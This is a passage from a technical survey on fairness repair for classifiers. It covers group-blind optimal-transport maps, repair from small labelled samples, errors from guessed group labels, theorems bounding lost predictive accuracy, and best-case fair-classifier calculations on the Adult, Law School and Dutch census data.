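Zhou and Mareček's group-blind map treats everyone with the same features the same way. The only group information it uses is one distribution for each of the two groups. These distributions might come from a census or from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a developer may test a system. The amended AI Act requires EU member states to have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2027.

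Let P_i be the share of all applicants with feature value i, and let P_i^A and P_i^B be the shares within each group. The map moves a fraction w_ij of each record at value i to value j. A record can therefore split into several weighted copies. After the map, the share of group A at value j is the sum of P_i^A w_ij over all i. The difference between the groups at j is

$$\sum_i \big(P_i^A - P_i^B\big)\, w_{ij} = \sum_i \gamma_{ij} V_i, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = P_i\, w_{ij}, \quad V_i = \frac{P_i^A - P_i^B}{P_i}$$

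Total repair requires this sum to be zero at every j. V_i is positive at values where group A is overrepresented and negative where B is. So at each destination, what is mapped from values where A is overrepresented must balance what is mapped from values where B is. The formula does not use any individual's group.

If the features reveal the group perfectly, the restriction to one map costs nothing. In the toy data, V is 2 for every x below 1 and −2 for every x above 1. Adding 0.5 below 1 and subtracting 0.5 above 1 satisfies the condition, and this is exactly the barycentre map. Overlapping groups are harder. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and a feature has three values:

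| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Group B | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| V | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A group-specific map would give one value to A's low half and B's middle half, and a higher value to A's middle half and B's high half. That closes the gap and keeps the order within both groups. A group-blind map must treat middle applicants in A and B the same way, so its balance condition requires low and high applicants to get the same distribution of values. If those values are lower on average than the middle applicants' values, the order in group B reverses. If they are higher, the order in group A reverses. Otherwise, everyone gets the same average value. So a group-blind map that closes the gap here must violate within-group fairness or erase the feature.

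A map that meets the condition always exists, because the designer can send every record to the target distribution at random, regardless of its original value, but this removes all the information in the feature. To keep as much of it as possible, Zhou and Mareček look for the map that moves records the least on average, with a small extra term that spreads each record over several destinations. Their algorithm starts from a table that gives more weight to short moves. It then repeatedly rescales the rows to match the applicants' distribution, rescales the columns to match the target, and reweights the entries in each column so that the balance condition holds. Each round also applies correction factors to account for the changes made in earlier rounds. The process converges to the unique best table, provided that every feature value occurs among the applicants.

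Designers can also allow a tolerance Θ_j for the imbalance at each destination. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most half the sum of the tolerances. Zhou and Mareček tested this on simulated exam scores with 41 possible values. A tolerance of 0.01 at each value limits the distance to 0.205, and a tolerance of 0.001 limits it to 0.0205. Without the balance condition, their map gave the whole pool the target distribution but left the two groups' distributions visibly different. Very small tolerances made the computation unstable because some entries became too large or too small for the computer to represent.

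Features can also be mapped to a distribution other than a barycentre. In Zhou and Mareček's example, a school's new exam format has temporarily lowered scores, particularly among disadvantaged applicants. The school maps the new scores to the distribution of the old ones, for which it chose its cut-off, so it can keep that cut-off.

A real decision requires combining the predictions for a person's weighted copies into one answer. In tests on Adult and COMPAS, Zhou and Mareček ran a random forest on every copy and accepted the person if copies with at least 5% of the weight received a positive prediction. This threshold weakens the guarantee, because balance equalizes the average weight of positive copies across groups but not the share of people who reach 5%. If every member of group A had 10% positive weight, while a tenth of group B had 100% and the rest had none, the averages would match,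 but the rule would accept everyone in A and only a tenth of B.

The tests also left some group information in place. Zhou and Mareček adjusted only features whose distributions differed between groups by more than 0.1 in total variation distance. For sex on Adult, these were age and weekly hours. Education differed by 0.07, so they did not adjust it, though it mattered much more to the forest than hours did. The correction worked less well for sex than for race. When they dropped hours and adjusted age and education, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates improved, but F1, a measure of prediction quality, fell.

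A larger limitation is that the tests computed V from the labelled records themselves, because no separate population data were available. They therefore did not test the assumption on which the method depends, that applicants are an unbiased sample of the population. People who apply for loans differ from people who don't, and the differences may vary by group. In the three-value example, suppose the actual applicants in A are 50% low, 30% middle and 20% high, and those in B are 70% middle and 30% high. The whole pool still matches what the designer would expect from the population figures, so the designer has no sign of a problem. But a map that sends low and high applicants to one value and middle applicants to another now puts 70% of A and 30% of B at the first value.

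Population data must also cover the features that the map changes. A census records age and education but not repayment history. Zhou and Mareček note that some countries don't record certain group memberships at all, such as race in France and caste in India. Their method also handles only two groups at a time.

### Repair learned from a small labelled sample

An organisation without population figures can collect its own from volunteers, as Langbridge and colleagues' employer does with its survey. For each feature, their method smooths each group's sample into a distribution over evenly spaced values, then uses these distributions to compute the transport plans to the barycentre.

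An archived value usually falls between two grid points. The method picks one of the two at random, with the nearer one more likely, and then draws the repaired value at random from the destinations the plan gives for that point. Drawing at random keeps the number of records unchanged, whereas splitting each record into weighted copies would multiply it. But two people with identical records can receive different repaired values.

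Langbridge and colleagues measured the gap between the groups' distributions with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. In simulations with 500 labelled and 5,000 archived records, the repair reduced the divergence on one feature from 7.49 to 0.09 in the labelled sample and from 6.28 to 0.39 in the archive. An earlier point-by-point method reached 0.007 on the labelled records but cannot repair any others. Using more than about 500 labelled records improved results in the archive only a little.

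The Adult data were harder to repair. The groups were men and women, with 10,000 labelled records and 35,222 archived ones. In the archive, the measure fell from 1.31 to 0.37 for weekly hours, but only from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. Before repair, it was about twice as high in the labelled set as in the archive, which Langbridge and colleagues take as a sign that the labelled records did not fully represent the archive. A voluntary survey would probably be even less representative. Zhou and Mareček warn that response rates could vary between groups if a bank sent a questionnaire to a hundred thousand customers.

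Each archived record still needs a known or estimated group label. A designer could avoid this by using the sample only to estimate the two group distributions, then building a group-blind map from them. Zhou and Mareček credit the idea of using research data this way to Anthony Quinn and Robert Shorten, two of Langbridge's co-authors.

### Guessed membership

The alternative is to guess each person's group. Langbridge and colleagues suggest treating the archive as a mixture of the groups' distributions and assigning each record to the group that fits it best. They leave errors in these assignments for later work, but simple cases show the effect of such errors.

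Suppose the lender in the toy example guesses the group from something unrelated to x, such as first names, and gets 10% of each group wrong. Correctly labelled members of A gain 0.5, and wrongly labelled members of A lose 0.5. The average of x in A becomes 0.9 instead of 1.0, and in B it becomes 1.1. The difference between the averages falls from 1 to 0.2, so a 10% error rate leaves 20% of the original difference. The errors also reverse the order of 9% of pairs within A. For example, a wrongly labelled member with x = 0.9 is mapped to 0.4, while a correctly labelled one with x = 0.1 is mapped to 0.6.

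Errors in guessing group membership do more harm when the guess comes from the features. In the earlier example of overlapping groups, x runs from 0 to 1 in A and from 0.5 to 1.5 in B. If we assign everyone below 0.75 to A, a quarter of each group gets the wrong label, and half the difference in averages remains. The wrong correction goes to the top quarter of A and the bottom quarter of B. An applicant in A at 0.8 drops to 0.55 and ends up below another in A who rises from 0.4 to 0.65. Guesses from features will be much more accurate for sex on Adult than for race on COMPAS, judging by how well Ceccon and colleagues could predict each.

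A map that relies on a guess from the features is itself a function of the features alone, so it is a group-blind map without the balance condition. Zhou and Mareček's V contains the same information in a more useful form. By Bayes' rule,

$$V_i = \frac{P(A \mid i)}{P(A)} - \frac{P(B \mid i)}{P(B)}$$

which records how likely each group is at value i instead of committing to one of them. At a value where a person is equally likely to belong to either of two equally large groups, V is zero, while a guess would apply one group's full correction.

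A lender with a small sample labelled by group can measure how often its guesses of group membership are wrong and enlarge the correction to compensate. With 10% errors in the toy data, moving people by 0.625 instead of 0.5 makes the two groups' averages equal. But it also increases the distance between a wrongly labelled person and a correctly labelled one with the same record from 1 to 1.25, which leaves the people the lender has misclassified worse off.

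## What proofs say about lost predictive information

A map that closes the score gap may erase information the classifier needs, even when everyone's group label is correct. Proofs are useful because they cover every possible classifier, not only the ones somebody has tried. Most of these proofs depend on whether people from different groups who receive the same mapped features also have the same chance of the outcome.

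### Different outcomes on the same features

In the toy data, groups A and B are the same size, and x runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 1 to 2 in group B. The barycentre map sends both groups to the same values z, from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the outcome is positive for the upper half of each group. A cut-off of 0.5 on x classifies everyone in A correctly but accepts all of B, half of them wrongly, so it is right for 75% of people. A cut-off of 1.5 does equally well, and no other cut-off on x does better. After the map, a cut-off of 1 on z classifies everyone correctly.

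Now suppose instead that everyone with x above 1 is positive and everyone else is negative, so a cut-off of 1 on x classifies everyone correctly. After the map, people from A and B are equally common at every value of z, but everyone from A is negative and everyone from B is positive. No classifier that sees only z can be right more than half the time.

Because the features and the map are the same in both cases, a designer who looks only at the features can't know whether the map will raise accuracy from 75% to 100% or lower it from 100% to 50%. The table shows two more cases.

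| Who is positive | Base rate in A | Base rate in B | Best accuracy with one cut-off on x | Best accuracy with one cut-off on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of each group | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Everyone with x above 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Each person with chance x/2 | 25% | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Upper half of A, lower half of B | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

A map can raise accuracy even though rewriting data cannot create information. Khodadadian and colleagues explain that a real classifier comes from a limited family, such as logistic regressions, and transforming its inputs can make up for what that family cannot express. In the first row, a decision tree with three cut-offs on x would also reach 100%.

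Mapping can also improve accuracy when the groups overlap. Let x run from 0 to 1 in A and from 0.5 to 1.5 in B, with the upper half of each group positive again. Between 0.5 and 1, everyone in A is positive and everyone in B is negative, so no classifier that uses only x can exceed 75% accuracy. The group-specific map allows 100% because it uses the group label. A classifier that already receives the label gains nothing in principle, since it could compute the map itself.

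### When a map loses nothing

So loss should be measured against what the features and the group predict together. Let the outcome Y be 1 or 0, and let η_s(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for a member of group s with features x. The map turns the features X into Z = T_s(X). It loses no predictive information if the best possible score computed from Z alone equals η_s(X) for everyone.

Two conditions together are sufficient:

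1. Within each group, the map is invertible, meaning that no two different records end up with the same mapped features.
2. Among people with the same mapped features, the outcome is independent of the group.

The proof takes two steps. Under the first condition, anyone who knows Z and the group can recover X, so Z and the group predict the outcome exactly as well as X and the group. Under the second condition, the group adds nothing once Z is known. Therefore

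$$P(Y=1 \mid X, s) = P(Y=1 \mid Z, s) = P(Y=1 \mid Z)$$

and the best score from the mapped features equals the best score from the original features and the group. Because the scores are equal person by person, every measure of quality survives, including accuracy at any cut-off, AUC and calibration.

The first row of the table meets both conditions, but the other three fail the second condition. In the second row, for example, a member of A at z = 1.2 has no chance of the outcome, while a member of B at the same z is certain to have it.

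The proof doesn't require the map to be invertible. A map can merge records that differ only in hair length if hair length doesn't help predict the outcome once the other features are known. Merging loses predictive information when the merged people have different chances of the outcome. Feldman and colleagues' method gives everyone in a quantile bucket the same value, but if the buckets are narrow, people in the same bucket will usually have similar chances.

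Replacing each person's record with their own chance of a positive outcome, η_s(x), never loses predictive information, because two people with the same value have the same chance whichever group they come from. However, this map need not close the score gap between groups. The average of the true chances in a group is the group's base rate, so the best scores have a gap at least as large as the difference in base rates. In the Law School data, the base rates differ by 0.198, so a score that makes the best use of both features and race must have a gap of at least 0.198.

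### Unequal base rates rule out a free total repair

The same reasoning gives a general result about total repair. Suppose a map loses nothing and also gives every group the same distribution of mapped features. A group's base rate is the average chance of the outcome among its members:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid Z, s) \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid Z) \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid Z)\big]$$

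The second equality holds because the group adds no information about the outcome once Z is known, and the third because Z has the same distribution in every group. The last expression doesn't depend on s, so every group has the same base rate. Therefore, when base rates differ, total repair must lose some information about the outcome.

A map can lose predictive information even when the groups have equal base rates. In the last row of the table, both base rates are 50%, yet the map loses all of it. The map pairs the top of group A with the top of group B, but the top of A has the same outcome as the bottom of B. The map 2 − x for group B would have lost nothing in this case, although it looks absurd in the others.

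The size of the loss is easiest to compute for squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome. Let q_A(z) and q_B(z) be the chances of the outcome for members of A and B whose mapped value is z, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. For a total repair that is invertible within each group, the best score from z is the weighted average of the two chances, and the squared error rises by

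$$\pi_A\,\pi_B\;\mathbb{E}\big[(q_A(Z) - q_B(Z))^2\big]$$

This is 0.25 in the second row of the table, the same as the error from giving everyone a score of 0.5. In the third row the two chances differ by 0.5 at every z, and the rise is 0.0625.

The average of q_A − q_B is the difference in base rates, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The squared error therefore rises by at least π_A π_B times the squared base-rate difference, whether or not the map is invertible. In the Law School data this minimum is 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.198² ≈ 0.005, about a twentieth of the 0.098 squared error from giving every student the overall pass rate as a score. It is small mainly because the base-rate difference is squared. With equally large groups it would still be only about 0.01.

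*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the exact minimum increase in squared error, not just a lower bound, for predictors whose scores have the same distribution in every group. This minimum is the average squared transport distance from each group's best scores to their barycentre. With two groups, it equals π_A π_B times the squared transport distance between the groups' best scores, where π_A and π_B are the groups' population shares. The theorem requires each group's best scores to have a density.

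In the third row of the table, the best scores run from 0 to 0.5 in A and from 0.5 to 1 in B. The distance between the two groups' scores is 0.5, so the squared error must rise by at least 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The barycentre map on the features reaches this minimum because the score is proportional to x. Lazri and colleagues' map stretches both groups over the whole population's range. This doubles A's scores, so each person in A moves by an amount equal to their original score. The squared error then rises by 0.083, a third more than the minimum.

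That extra rise comes from keeping the baseline model fixed, not from the map. With a single feature, every order-preserving total repair sends two people of equal rank within their groups to the same value, so the mapped value gives only that rank. Barycentre, population and median targets all preserve this same information. Retraining the model on the stretched data would reduce the rise to 0.0625. The choice of target affects how far records move and how well an old model works on them, but not how much one feature can still predict.

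### Keeping accuracy at a single cut-off

Preserving accuracy at one cut-off requires much less than preserving every score. The best decision for a person depends only on whether their chance of the outcome is above or below the cut-off. If everyone mapped to the same value is on the same side of the cut-off, merging them changes no decision.

For example, if members of group A at some mapped value have a 60% chance of repaying a loan and members of group B have a 90% chance, with equal numbers of each, the best score from the mapped features is 75%. A lender with a 50% cut-off accepts both groups with or without the map, so its accuracy doesn't change. A lender that needs an 80% chance to break even would accept only the members of B without the map, and nobody with it. If every mapped value had these repayment rates, the base rates would be 60% and 90%, and total repair would leave accuracy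 unchanged at the 50% cut-off but lower it at 80%.

The Law School dataset is close to this situation. Predicting a pass for every student satisfies demographic parity and is only about 0.7 points less accurate than logistic regression, so enforcing parity need not lower accuracy by more than that at the usual cut-off. A small loss of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a map has kept the predictive information. The AUC would fall if the map made the model worse at ranking students by their chance of passing.

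*Fair Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (Gaucher et al., 2023) derives the best rule for a yes-or-no decision that must satisfy demographic parity. It is the best unconstrained rule, with each person's chance of the outcome replaced by the solution of the fair regression problem, which is the score moved to the barycentre. In the third row of the table, this rule accepts the upper half of each group, with an accuracy of 62.5%. The barycentre map on the features leads to the same decisions.

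### A floor under the groups' error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that needs no knowledge of the features. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \;\ge\; |p_A - p_B|$$

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. The proof is short. If 92% of a group will pass and the classifier predicts a pass for 80% of the group, it must be wrong about at least 12%. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its share of positive predictions. Under demographic parity that share is one number a for both groups. The distance from p_A to p_B cannot exceed the distance from p_A to a plus the distance from a to p_B, and each of these is at most one group's error rate.

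It follows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. This limit applies to every map and every model, including those that use group membership. It is also tight, since in the second row of the toy table the base rates differ by 1 and each group has a 50% error rate after the map.

The next table applies it to two benchmarks. The Law School figures use the counts given earlier. In Adult's complete records, about 31.2% of the 30,527 men and 11.4% of the 14,695 women earn more than $50,000.

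| | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 92.1% white, 72.3% non-white | 31.2% men, 11.4% women |
| The two error rates sum to at least | 19.8 points | 19.9 points |
| Error in the worse-served group, at least | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Overall error, at least | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Overall error if everyone gets the same prediction | 11.0% | 24.8% |

The floor on overall error is lower than the other figures because a classifier can put all the necessary errors in the smaller group. A law school with perfect foresight could predict every white student's result correctly and achieve parity by wrongly predicting a pass for 19.8% of the non-white students. These errors would affect only 3.2% of all students. Zhao and Gordon note more generally that overall error can be small even when the minority group's error is large.

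Logistic regression on Law School has an error of about 10%, well above the theorem's 3.2% minimum, so the theorem does not imply that parity would increase it. The theorem matters for strong predictors. For example, a test that was wrong for 2% of each group could not stay that accurate under demographic parity if the base rates were 20 points apart. The theorem also assumes the best possible prediction, which real features don't allow. In the third row of the toy table, it allows an accuracy of 75%, but no classifier with demographic parity exceeds 62.5%.

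When the groups' mapped features match only approximately, the lower bound on their combined error rates falls. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), the error rates sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the total variation distance between the groups' mapped features. Random repair at a level of 90% leaves a distance of at most 0.1, so the Law School bound falls from 19.8 points to as little as 9.8. At 80% repair, the distance may be as large as 0.2 and the bound can disappear. Partial repair may still reduce accuracy in such cases, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

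The same 2019 paper by Zhao and Gordon contains a more favourable result. If the best decision rules for the two groups are close, matching the groups' representations also brings their error rates close together. In the first row of the toy table, the rules on the mapped feature are identical, and both groups have an error of zero.

### The transport bound and its flaw

Neither the losslessness condition nor the base-rate floor tells a designer which target distribution to choose. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* offers a bound for that purpose. It assumes that the chance η_s(x) changes by at most K for each unit of change in x. The extra error of the best classifier on the mapped features, compared with the best classifier on the original features and the group, is then supposed to be at most

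$$2\sqrt{2}\,K\,\Big(\sum_s \pi_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s, \nu)\Big)^{1/2}$$

where μ_s is the distribution of group s's features and ν is the common target. The quantity in brackets is the average squared distance that records move, which is smallest for the barycentre with population weights.

The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose two equally large groups have identical feature distributions, and the outcome rate is 10% in one group and 90% in the other, whatever a person's features. The groups already match, so nobody moves and the distance is zero. Within each group, the chance of the outcome doesn't vary with x, so K can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the bound is zero. A classifier that knows the group is wrong 10% of the time, but one that sees only the features is wrong 50% of the time, because half of the people at every x have the outcome, so the actual loss is 0.4.

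The second row of the toy table is another counterexample. The chance is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B, so K is again effectively zero, yet the map reduces a perfect classifier to random guessing.

The error is in the first step of the proof in the appendix. That step applies the best classifier for the original data, which accepts a person from group s if η_s(x) is above one half, to the mapped features. The resulting rule accepts the person if η_s(T_s(x)) is above one half, so it still depends on s, but the proof counts it among the classifiers that use only the mapped features. The argument therefore limits only the extra error of a classifier that keeps using the group after the map. That quantity is of little interest, because if the map is invertible, a classifier retrained with the group label loses no accuracy.

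The flawed step reappears in later work. A chapter of Gordaliza Pastor's doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, presents the 2019 conference version of the paper and contains the same theorem and the same step. The 2020 *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* and Gordaliza Pastor's 2022 seminar slides, *Analyzing the structural relationship between distributions using optimal transport*, restate the theorem without correction. As late as 2025, *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* cites the bound in support of the barycentre. The simplified formula after the theorem in the 2018 version has a separate error. It uses the squared distance between the groups instead of the distance.

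The bound can be repaired with one more term. Compare the best classifier with one that ignores the group and uses the pooled chance π_A η_A(z) + π_B η_B(z). The extra error is then at most

$$2K\Big(\sum_s \pi_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s, \nu)\Big)^{1/2} + 4\,\pi_A\,\pi_B\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta_A(Z) - \eta_B(Z)\big|$$

The added term measures how differently the two groups' outcomes depend on the same raw value. In the counterexample it equals 4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is above the true loss of 0.4.

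The added term is zero if people with the same features have the same chance in both groups. The original argument then works, and moving records as little as possible does limit the loss. In the third row of the toy table, K is 0.5 and everyone moves by 0.5, so the corrected bound is 0.5, compared with a true loss of 0.125. But if a person's chance equals their rank within their group, the barycentre map loses no predictive information, even though the first term alone is 1. The distance moved is a sensible guide to lost information only when the differences between the groups' features reflect real differences in chance.

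### Matching within outcome classes

Total repair requires the mapped features to have the same distribution in every group. Zhao and colleagues instead match the groups' distributions separately among people with the outcome and among people without it, so any classifier on the mapped features satisfies equalized odds.

Two groups with unequal base rates can still have equal true and false positive rates. If a law school's classifier predicts a pass for 90% of eventual passers and 30% of eventual failers in both groups, its error is 11.6% for white students and 15.5% for non-white students. The base-rate floor on error does not apply because the classifier doesn't satisfy demographic parity. Equal true and false positive rates also allow a perfect classifier in principle, which total repair would rule out.

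To learn such a representation, Zhao and colleagues train a network against two adversaries, one that tries to predict the group among people with the outcome and one that does the same among people without it. The prediction term adds the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. The group and the outcome are needed only for training, and the finished network applies the same map to everyone. When equalized odds holds exactly, neither group's error rate can exceed the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the law school example this limit is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the guarantee is loose.

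The price is that the score gap stays open. At any cut-off, the difference between the groups' positive rates is the base-rate difference multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Averaging over all cut-offs gives

$$\text{score gap} = |p_A - p_B| \times (\text{average score of positives} - \text{average score of negatives})$$

provided that positives pass every cut-off at least as often as negatives. If eventual passers averaged 0.92 and eventual failers 0.72, the Law School gap would be about 0.04. A sharper classifier has a wider gap, up to a maximum of 0.198 for a perfect one.

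On the toy data, the result of this approach depends on who is positive. When everyone with x above 1 is positive, group A has no positives and group B has no negatives, so there is nothing to match. The features can stay unchanged, which keeps accuracy at 100% and the score gap at 0.5. When the upper half of each group is positive, the barycentre map meets the requirement and also closes the gap.

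Matching within outcome classes still loses information when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. Suppose the law school's mapped record has only two values, strong and weak, and 90% of eventual passers and 30% of eventual failers in each group are strong. Because the base rates differ, 63% of weak white students and 27% of weak non-white students will pass. The best rule with the group label would predict a pass for weak white students and a fail for weak non-white students. The best rule without the label predicts a pass for both, which lowers accuracy by about 2 points. Restoring those 2 points would mean using race in the decision and giving up equalized odds.

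Khodadadian and colleagues analyze this trade-off for their map in front of a fixed classifier. The smallest achievable disparity falls as the cap on prediction error rises, until it reaches zero. The curve is convex, so each further reduction in disparity increases error by more than the last. The same holds for demographic parity. This convexity is a theoretical reason to consider partial correction.

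### Distortion or real difference

The implications of these theorems for a real case depend on why the groups' features differ. Either bias in measurement or opportunity has distorted one group's records, or the records are accurate and the groups really differ.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian call the assumption that records are distorted "we're all equal" and the assumption that they are accurate "what you see is what you get". They distinguish the traits a decision-maker wants to know from the features on record, and argue that fairness definitions suited to one assumption conflict with those suited to the other. Total repair relies on the first assumption. If the second holds instead, total repair gives the same mapped record to people who differ in ways that matter for the outcome.

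In her slides, Gordaliza Pastor expresses the first assumption as a model. Each person has an underlying value drawn from a distribution common to all groups, and an unknown function specific to the group warps this value into the recorded feature. Repair means undoing the warp. She and her colleagues also present a test of whether a given family of warps, such as shifts and changes of scale, can explain the differences between several distributions. The test can reject a proposed form of distortion, but it cannot show that a difference is a distortion, because a real difference of one unit and a measurement error of one unit produce the same features.

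Even when the features are distorted, optimal transport recovers the underlying values only if the distortion is itself an optimal map. With one feature, the distortion must keep everyone in the same order. The distortion in the last row of the toy table changes that order, so the map fails even though the groups are equal in every relevant sense. With several features, a distortion could rotate the records or swap two of them, and a transport map would then pair the wrong people.

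Outcome labels can help show whether a map has lost predictive information when the features alone cannot. A designer with labelled records can compare the two groups' outcome rates at each mapped value. If the rates agree and the map is invertible, it has lost no predictive information. If one group's rate is consistently higher, the map has removed a difference that predicts the recorded outcome.

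This check is only as good as the recorded outcomes. Suppose that 30% of each group reoffends, but police detect half of the offences in group A and 80% in group B. The recorded rates are then 15% and 24%. A map that was perfect for actual reoffending would fail the check, because group B would have more recorded offences at equal mapped values. Zhao and Gordon's floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates would be 9 points when errors are measured against the records, but zero when they are measured against actual reoffending. Johndrow and Lum make this kind of argument about drug arrests. Equalized odds has the same weakness, since it sorts people by recorded outcome.

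Many real gaps are probably part distortion and part real difference. Suppose the chance of the outcome is x/2 in group A, but x is 0.4 too high for everyone in group B, so the chance in B is (x − 0.4)/2. The base rates are 25% in A and 55% in B. Scoring everyone by x/2 produces a score gap of 0.5. Subtracting 0.4 from every x in B reduces the gap to 0.3 and makes the scores more accurate. Closing the remaining 0.3 raises the squared error by at least 0.25 × 0.3² ≈ 0.023, because that part of the gap reflects a real difference in base rates.

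## Simulations and best-case calculations

Whether a map loses predictive information depends on how the features, group and outcome are related, which a designer rarely knows exactly. Some researchers therefore estimate the relationship from a dataset and compute the best performance any classifier could achieve under that estimate. Others generate or alter the data themselves, so they know the true relationship. Either approach can separate the loss caused by a map from the faults of a particular model.

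### Estimating the best possible fair classifier

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach, using three datasets. It grouped people by race in Law School and by sex in Adult and the 2001 Dutch census.

The method divides the space of records into cells and treats everyone in a cell as if they had the same features. For each cell it needs four shares, those of each group's members with and without the outcome. By the researchers' sampling bound, a cell needs about 1,000 records to keep all four shares within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence. The real records would therefore support only 48 cells for Adult, 20 for Law School and 59 for the Dutch census. To get finer cells, the researchers trained a neural network on each dataset to produce artificial records resembling the real ones.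 They drew one million records from each network and sorted them into 256 cells.

A million artificial records cannot contain more information about the population than the real records used to generate them. In the Law School data, the 256 cells average about 81 real students each, only 13 of them non-white. The total variation distance between the artificial and real records was at most 0.06 for every combination of group and outcome, but the researchers measured it with the coarser cells, not the 256 used in the analysis.

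The next step finds the best classifier for these cells. Let p_i¹ and p_i⁰ be the shares of all people who are in cell i with and without the outcome. Without any fairness requirement, the best decision d_i* is 1 (positive) if the outcome is more common than not in the cell, and 0 otherwise. A fair classifier may instead give cell i a positive decision with any probability d_i between 0 and 1, and the accuracy it loses is

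$$\sum_i (p_i^1 - p_i^0)(d_i^* - d_i)$$

If P_i^A and P_i^B are the shares of groups A and B in cell i, demographic parity within a tolerance ε requires

$$\Big|\sum_i (P_i^A - P_i^B)\,d_i\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

Both expressions are linear in the probabilities d_i, so a standard linear programme finds the best fair classifier in a fraction of a second. This classifier changes the decisions that reduce accuracy least. Suppose a cell holds 4% of all people and 55% of them have the outcome. Rejecting them instead of accepting them lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, because accepting them is right only slightly more often than rejecting them. If 90% had the outcome, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points.

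Other requirements fit the same form, including equalized odds, equal accuracy across groups, and a version of individual fairness in which people in neighbouring cells must have similar chances of a positive decision.

### The cost of not knowing the group

Lazri and colleagues ran the programme with and without the group as an input. With the group as an input, the classifier could usually meet any one group requirement with little loss of accuracy. Meeting two requirements at once was harder. Pairs that included equal accuracy caused larger losses on Adult and Law School, while on the Dutch data the pairs that caused larger losses included demographic parity.

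Under strict equal accuracy combined with equal false-positive rates, removing group membership from the classifier's inputs lowered accuracy further, by about 3 points on Adult and 10 on Law School. The Law School figure is probably related to the equal-accuracy requirement itself. Predicting a pass for everyone is right for 92% of white students and 72% of non-white students. One way to remove that difference is to make more mistakes about white students. A classifier that uses race can do this without affecting anyone else, but one that doesn't has to change its decisions for everyone in a cell.

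The 10 points are therefore a poor guide to how much knowing the group helps in general. On the Law School dataset, for demographic parity combined with equalized odds, accuracy averaged over tolerances from 0 to 0.2 was 91.0% with race and 90.7% without it.

The rule about neighbouring cells made decisions change gradually from cell to cell. Without it, the programme achieved equal accuracy partly by giving neighbouring cells opposite decisions, which is hard to justify to the people in them. But adding the rule to any three group requirements reduced accuracy to about 50%.

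Doubling the number of cells from 256 to 512 raised average accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.4 points. Lazri and colleagues describe these gains as marginal, but on Adult the gain was larger than from the previous doubling, so the 256-cell classifier is not quite the best possible one. Comparisons between settings look more reliable than the accuracy levels themselves. With equal accuracy and equalized odds both required on Law School, for example, not knowing race lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points with 256 cells and 3.7 with 512.

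### The extra cost of hiding the group

In the last step, the researchers hold the fair classifier fixed and look for a map, a matrix giving the probability of moving a person from each cell to another. Each group gets its own matrix if group membership is available; otherwise everyone shares one group-blind matrix. The optimisation rewards accuracy and penalises any remaining difference between the groups' distributions over cells, subject to the fairness requirements.

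Before mapping, the total variation distance between the groups over the 256 cells was 0.46 on Adult, 0.28 on the Dutch data and 0.49 on Law School. When the classifier also receives the group label, the distance is 1 because the label is part of the record. In most settings, the maps reduced the distance to zero or nearly zero.

The table shows the accuracy lost in this step, in percentage points, averaged over three tolerances for the group requirements, from strict to loose.

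| Requirements on the fair classifier | Adult, group known | Adult, unknown | Dutch, known | Dutch, unknown | Law School, known | Law School, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Equal accuracy and equalized odds | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
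| Demographic parity and neighbour rule | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Equal accuracy and neighbour rule | 2.1 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Equalized odds and neighbour rule | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Hiding the group thus typically lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less. This loss is measured against a classifier that was already less accurate because it was constrained to be fair, so the total loss from an unconstrained classifier to a fair one on mapped features is larger.

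In the toy data, when each person's chance of the outcome is x/2, demographic parity alone lowers the best possible accuracy from 75% to 62.5%, and the barycentre map lowers it no further. By Lazri and colleagues' measure, the loss from hiding the group is therefore zero here, although accuracy has fallen by 12.5 points.

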